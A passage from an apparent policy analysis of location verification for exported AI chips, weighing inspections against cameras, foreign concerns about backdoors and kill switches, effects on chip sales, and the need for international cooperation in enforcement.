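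They rate both the walkthrough and the fixed cameras "relatively invasive", but the cameras only during setup. Many operators would probably find the cameras more invasive, since a walkthrough ends after an hour, whereas cameras record every repair and visitor for as long as they are installed. For a single doubtful result, the walkthrough is the more proportionate choice. CSET's finding that video is not secure enough to verify location matters less here, because the auditor already has the timing results and the owner's explanation to compare with the video.

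Inspections too can be deceived, as the 2026 Super Micro indictment alleges happened with its replica servers.

The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on routine visits to individual nuclear facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to consider a wider range of information about each country. An export inspector who visits only the registered data centre could likewise confirm that 950 chips are present without learning where the other 50 went.

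### Backdoors and kill switches

Foreign governments may object to location checks however carefully the regulator limits the records. In July 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. It asked whether Nvidia's products contained backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security features. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, links the questioning to American calls for location verification.

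Nvidia publicly denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that they never should have them. The denial is compatible with a location check, because a chip can sign a reply without letting anyone control it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the same point and adds that companies like Nvidia already collect far more invasive data about their customers. A Chinese regulator might still object to both kinds of data.

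Supporters also point out that the bill addresses kill switches, although it does not ban them. A suspicious government can find the idea in the research that inspired the proposal, where IAPS suggests that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places. This would require mechanisms that a location check does not provide, but the suggestion gives foreign buyers a reason to ask what a later firmware update might add.

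The part of the chip that would sign replies is designed to protect customers' data from everyone else, including the cloud company. Dalton argues that connecting it to a network would defeat that purpose. This seems overstated, because chips with this feature already send signed statements to outsiders, who use them to confirm that the protection is switched on. A location check would not have to give the landmark access to the data. It would make such exchanges more frequent and add code that might contain bugs, so the new firmware deserves outside review.

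### Would buyers go elsewhere?

The chip industry also warns that tracking would reduce its sales. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report, says that opponents including the Semiconductor Industry Association fear the bill would hurt chip exports. It also describes a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders in which three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argue that more reliable verification would speed up export approvals, open new markets and lead to larger contracts. The companies acknowledge in the letter that they would benefit, since they develop location-tracking technology.

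None of these predictions comes from a buyer. The companies' argument is plausible if buyers would otherwise face a slow licence or a refusal, but weak if they could get the chips anyway. A 2025 proposal from rebuilding.tech shows how the trade might work. BIS would lower the annual limit on what a firm in certain less trusted countries could import under a simplified procedure from the equivalent of 1,700 H100s to 200. The firm could still import up to 1,700 if the additional chips had a "High Security" certification. To Washington, the higher limit looks like a reward for verification, but a lawful buyer might see it as the allowance it already had, with a new condition.

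Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence than either side's letters. In December 2025 it presented its monitoring software as optional. Less than a year later it made the software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, although Congress had not yet required it. Nvidia presumably thinks most of those customers will accept this rather than switch suppliers. But it announced the policy the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to begin a series of congressional hearings, so it may have accepted some lost sales to improve its position in Washington. Applying the rule only to non-US companies could also cause resentment.

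Buyers' chips may be tracked even without a disclosed location check. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in selected shipments that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. Trackers can follow chips in transit, when a ping-based check gets no reply. But the buyer doesn't know the trackers are there and can't see what they record, whereas a published location check can have rules about telling buyers and giving them access to the records.

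Foreign governments matter most at the end of the procedure, because American inspectors cannot enter a data centre abroad on their own authority. Joseph Hoefer argues in Tech Policy Press that tracking chips would require more international cooperation than exists. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the United States can follow chips through foreign companies' records without formal agreements with those companies' governments. Cooperation on a single case is easier, as the joint US and Singaporean visit to Megaspeed showed.
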